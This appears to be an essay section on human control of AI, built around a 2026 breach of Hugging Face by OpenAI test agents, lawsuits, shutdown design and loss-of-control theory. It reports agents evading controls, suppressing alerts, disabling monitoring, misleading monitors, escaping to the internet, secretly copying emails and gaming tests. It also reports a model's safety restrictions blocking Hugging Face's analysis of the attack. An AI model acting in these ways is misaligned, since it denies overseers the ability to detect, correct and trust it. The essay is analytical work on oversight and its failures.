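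Koulu had objected to similar wording in the European Commission's documents. In this case the wording could affect who pays. Both descriptions can be true, though, since people's decisions could have made the attack likely even if no human directed it. No court has yet tested the allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit seems to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The complaint about being singled out is fair, but if every lab knew of the problem, the attack was arguably easier to foresee.

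### Pauses, pacing and internal controls

Companies and governments proposed several other remedies, each of which puts a different party in control of something different.

| Response | Who would be in control | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a misconfigured test | The company's engineers | The test environment |
| Pausing training | The company's executives | Their own next models |
| "Pacing the frontier" | Companies and governments together | The speed of the industry |
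| The White House accord | Company boards and outside auditors | Each company's procedures |
| California's lawsuit | A judge | OpenAI's conduct |

OpenAI paused some training in the summer. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them gained unauthorised internet access. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research to improve later ones, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. If Anthropic finished such a model every 120 days, the wait would slow that research by at most about 12 per cent.

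These pauses show that executives can stop their own company's training, which counts against the idea that AI development runs entirely by itself. But they have no authority over a rival's. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the day of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman complain that the September pause came at "a real competitive cost". They therefore want shared standards that would not put cautious companies at a disadvantage. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocks this by remarking that somebody ought to do something about it. The joke is partly fair, because Altman runs one of the few companies that could slow down, but if he did so alone, he might only lose customers to the others.

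People who want to "pace the frontier" assume that companies and governments can solve this problem together. The phrase comes from the title of a letter and from a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The news agency ANI reported that Amodei wanted outside evaluators to work inside the companies, the industry to coordinate its pace, and countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step a company can take alone. Nobody controls the industry's speed yet, so pacing it would require a new form of control.

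The White House accord of 29 September, which President Trump signed with the heads of six technology companies, is more modest. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Those controls could have helped in July, when the people who handled the outage were not the ones who knew about the May warning. But the accord is voluntary, and it leaves each company to be overseen by its own board. It also doesn't include a democratic decision on whether to go ahead, as Ben Green's institutional oversight does.

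### Human control by automatic shutdown

OpenAI wrote in August that companies must ensure their systems "always remain under meaningful human control", borrowing the phrase campaigners had coined for weapons. In the same document it announced the goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

An incident on 20 September shows why a company might want both. California alleges that OpenAI detected an agent's escape within minutes, but that the training run continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. Under rules OpenAI announced in August, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Bainbridge recognised that some failures unfold too fast for people to respond. In those cases, an automatic shutdown can serve human purposes better than relying on a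 person to stop the system.

It doesn't remove the need for human judgement, however. Suppose a company runs 10,000 tests a day, of which 10 are dangerous. Its monitor catches 9 of them and wrongly flags about 100 of the rest, or 1 per cent. Checking all 109 alerts at 15 minutes each would take a person more than 27 hours. An automatic shutdown would stop the 9 dangerous tests immediately, along with the 100 harmless ones. A manager who finds it too expensive to stop so many harmless tests could make the monitor less sensitive, so that it stops only 10 of them but misses 4 dangerous tests instead of 1. The outcome depends heavily on who sets the threshold, as it does with the targeting software for drones.

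Monitoring can also fail. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, as Bonta notes in the lawsuit. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* cites sources who said that some unreleased models conceal their reasoning or produce explanations that mislead the people monitoring them. If an agent can affect what its monitor records, the company needs another way to check the monitor.

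### Why safety researchers doubt that control will last

This worry is central to safety researchers' case against the fourth claim in the premise of human control. They argue that people can control an AI system only if they can tell what it is doing, which becomes harder as systems become more capable. They conclude that control will eventually fail unless methods of control improve at least as fast as the systems do.

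The computer scientist Stuart Russell asks the companies how people can "retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves". In a November talk reported in Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*, he said he thinks significant losses of control are already happening. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, told NPR in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) that "we don't yet know how to safely control them". Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, has warned that people may soon be unable to supervise AI effectively, according to HotNews.ro's *Angajați ai celor mai mari companii de AI se tem*.

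Altman and Brockman go further, arguing that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. A retired woman with an honest and brilliant accountant might be in a similar position. He does everything she asks, but her finances become so complicated that she can no longer tell what to ask for. Altman and Brockman therefore propose limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. They suggest basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. They say society must decide how large the gap should be, but they do not say how it would decide.

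The July breach is better evidence that a company may fail to use the control it has than that control is impossible. OpenAI had monitors that would probably have caught the agents, but it did not run them. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

Later incidents are more troubling in this respect. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised person, but had never run the scripts. OpenAI suspected, but was not certain, that the cause was safety training meant to help models resist *prompt injections*, which are instructions that an outsider hides in material the model reads.

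In November, Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, put the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe at "close to zero". His company was the victim of the July breach, so he almost certainly knows the danger, but his business also depends on people sharing models freely. As Exame points out, his estimate is a personal judgement, and nobody can calculate the risk of a future catastrophe from the July investigation. The same applies to people who think the risk is high.

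### Losing control without a breach

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that people could also lose control without any AI system disobeying anyone, which they called *gradual disempowerment*. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises the 2025 argument that incentives could lead the economy, culture and states to each drift away from what people want, until people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

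An invented country shows how incentives might do this. Its government gets 70 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages, so it has a strong reason to keep people healthy, educated and employed, and a general strike would soon leave it short of money. Over 20 years, companies replace most of their staff with AI, because those that keep their staff go out of business. Taxes on wages now bring in only 20 per cent of revenue, and most of the rest comes from a few companies that run data centres. The government no longer worries much about a strike, but it does worry when those companies threaten to leave. People can still vote, but politicians have less reason to spend money on schools, and voters get much of their information from AI systems that the same companies own.

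Nobody in this country has lost control of a particular machine. A manager approved each replacement, and every system might have a trained overseer who could switch it off, as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires of high-risk systems. The overseers could not prevent the result because it came from thousands of separate decisions, each of which made sense to the person who made it. Winner described something similar as technological drift. Kulveit and colleagues add that drift might be harder to correct this time because the people who want to correct it would have less and less influence.

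The argument depends on whether governments serve citizens mainly because they need them. Norway earns a great deal from oil and gas, which take few people to produce, and remains a democracy with good public services. But it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and most Norwegians still work and pay taxes. The example suggests that institutions can survive when a government depends less on its citizens' labour, but it is not evidence that they would survive if the government hardly needed that labour at all.

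Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people are losing, limiting AI's influence and strengthening people's. Their prediction is difficult to test in time to act on it, because it would be hard to tell when a country had passed the point of no return. Still, they are safety researchers who put companies, governments and incentives at the centre of the danger, which STS scholars accuse the field of failing to do.

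### The review of 81 papers

The most systematic version of that accusation comes from Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who work on technology assessment in Switzerland and Germany. They asked what academics assume when they write that AI might escape human control and cause a catastrophe.

On 27 September 2024 the three researchers searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of academic literature, for terms such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". They found 233 results, of which 45 were duplicates. They excluded another 78 after checking abstracts and 29 more during the full analysis, which left 81 papers. At least two of them read each paper and recorded how it defined AI and risk, how it dealt with time and probability, and what social and material conditions it discussed.

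They found that many papers treat humans and machines as competitors and measure AI by its success in games and tests. A considerable share rely on qualities such as consciousness or sentience without showing how a machine could acquire them. One paper, for example, divides the future into the time before and after AI becomes self-aware.

Many papers also give precise numbers for things nobody can measure. One suggests that AI agents based on language models could help reduce the likelihood of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI to about 0.05 per cent. Another argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make speculation look like expertise and create pressure to act. Hälterlein and Weber had the same worry about the 83 per cent figure beside a target.

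They find that almost none of the papers discuss the chips, money, data centres or politics that AI depends on. Two exceptions are Thorstad, who points to physical and economic limits on growth, and Leggett, who compares an uncontrollable AI to a corporate market that people have already built and that serves only the return on capital.

Bareis and colleagues recommend paying less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how AI is embedded in society now. They list questions to help readers judge a prediction, including which metaphors the people making it use, whether they discuss ownership and infrastructure, and whether they have a personal, financial or political interest in drawing attention to AI.

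The choice of papers limits what the review can show. A search for "human extinction" and "rogue AI" will mostly find dramatic papers and miss a technical one on how to monitor an agent. The researchers chose the two databases because they expected high standards there, but they acknowledge that critical voices seem to publish elsewhere and that much of the debate takes place outside peer-reviewed journals. They mostly write "many" or "almost no" without giving the number of papers, so a reader can't tell how common each fault is. The review shows that many weak arguments passed peer review, but it doesn't show that the best arguments about loss of control are weak.

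### What the breaches do to the charge of speculation

Bareis and colleagues published their review in January 2026, six months before the Hugging Face breach. They called predictions of an AI catastrophe "wishful worries" rather than plausible futures that policymakers should prioritise.

Part of what they considered speculative has now happened. Agents evaded the controls on them, worked together without permission and attacked a company unrelated to their test. They did not need consciousness, a will of their own or superhuman intelligence. The breaches weaken the charge of speculation against anyone who predicted that AI agents would get out of control, but they support the objection to treating sentience as the turning point. Predictions of human extinction remain speculative, because an intrusion that the victim stopped after two and a half days is far less severe.

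The breaches strongly support the point about infrastructure and corporate power. OpenAI decided to test the models with fewer safeguards, leave its monitors off and resume testing after the outage. It also had a large say in what outsiders could find out. According to Fortune (2026), it asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their joint inquiry did not cover the missed warning in May. California says OpenAI has answered its subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages.

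The questions that Bareis and colleagues wrote for academic papers are also useful for examining OpenAI's August account. The company uses vivid metaphors, describing an "ecosystem" of agents, some of which "walked away" from the "collective". It has a financial interest in people believing that its models are extraordinarily capable, even if this publicity was bad. It describes its software in detail and gives a technical reason for resuming the tests, saying that staff had fixed the known faults. Bonta also looked for a commercial reason and alleges a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, in remarks quoted in the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

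If investigators concentrated on the company and treated the agents' behaviour as a distraction from corporate power, they would not learn why some agents joined the attack while others declined. Regulators need to know this to decide which tests are too dangerous to run. Suchman's concept of the assemblage is a better guide here than focusing on a rogue agent or a guilty company alone, because investigators who use it have to examine the agents, software, staff and commercial pressures together.

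### Control as reaching one's goals

Much of the dispute is over how to define loss of control. In September, a UN scientific panel described it as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, Hindustan Times reports. OpenAI had told California's investigators about more than 80 losses of control during testing, and had made 27 of them public by the time of the lawsuit. IBTimes UK notes that the larger figure does not mean there were 80 successful attacks.

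Chin and colleagues complain that people discuss loss of control at length without saying what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this view, a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook does not have much control over whether he eats. People could be in control without directing every AI system. They could also lose control because AI disrupted their lives, even if no AI gained control. The definition avoids two earlier disputes because it does not require the command over technology that Lee says people never had, or the control over AI that Nyholm thinks may sometimes be wrong.

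Control in this sense has four requirements. People must be able to set and change goals. They need a working *control loop*, meaning they can notice what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. They need *requisite variety*, a term from cybernetics for having enough different responses to handle the obstacles they meet. The people and systems they rely on must also have goals compatible enough with their own.

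Chin and colleagues also argue that control is relative to a person or group and to a level of goals, so one party can keep control while another loses it. Their requirements can be applied to three parties in the July breach.

| Requirement | OpenAI | Hugging Face | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting and changing goals | Could stop the tests at any time | Kept its goal of running a secure platform | Had no say in whether the tests took place |
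| Control loop | Staff saw a sign in May, but those handling the outage did not grasp its significance | Noticed the intrusion and stopped it | Depended on what the companies disclosed |
| Requisite variety | Blocked some routes, and the agents found others | Could not use its usual AI tools to analyse the attack | Had few defences against hundreds of agents |
| Fitting goals | The agents pursued test answers instead of an honest result | Relied on AI suppliers with other priorities | Relied on companies that were racing each other |

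OpenAI lost control of its agents mainly because its control loop failed. A stop button would have made little difference in early July, since the people who could have pressed it did not understand what was happening. According to California, the company noticed the problem in the September incident almost at once but was slow to intervene. Better detection had therefore exposed a weakness in the company's response. OpenAI kept much more control over its business. It could still decide when to resume training, and it continued to develop new models.

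Hugging Face had a better control loop than OpenAI, but it unexpectedly lacked variety. Its founder Thomas Wolf said that the company first tried to analyse the attack with its usual system, which was based on a closed model, but the model's safety restrictions blocked the analysis. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports that the company tried several models before turning to an open one that it could adapt. AI companies impose such restrictions to stop criminals from using their models for attacks. In this case, OpenAI had relaxed the restrictions on the attacking agents, while the restrictions on other models hindered Hugging Face's defence. A safeguard that increases one party's control can thus reduce another's. Wolf acknowledges that attackers can also use the open model that helped Hugging Face.

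The public had the least control of the three. People who rely on the internet did not choose the level of risk, could not observe the tests, and could intervene only after the breach, through an official such as California Attorney General Bonta. Bonta objects that governments, businesses and ordinary users should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. A court order could restrain OpenAI, but it would not give the public a say in other companies' tests.

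The definition's weakness is that people can gain control by expecting less. Suppose that such breaches become common, and people stop keeping medical records or private letters on any computer connected to the internet. Their new goal of avoiding leaks is attainable, and they reliably achieve it. Chin and colleagues partly anticipate this by counting giving up too soon, or replacing productive goals with unproductive ones, as ways to lose control. But then somebody has to judge which goals people should not have had to give up. The company running the tests, the firm it breached and the patients who no longer trust their hospital's computers would probably disagree about that.
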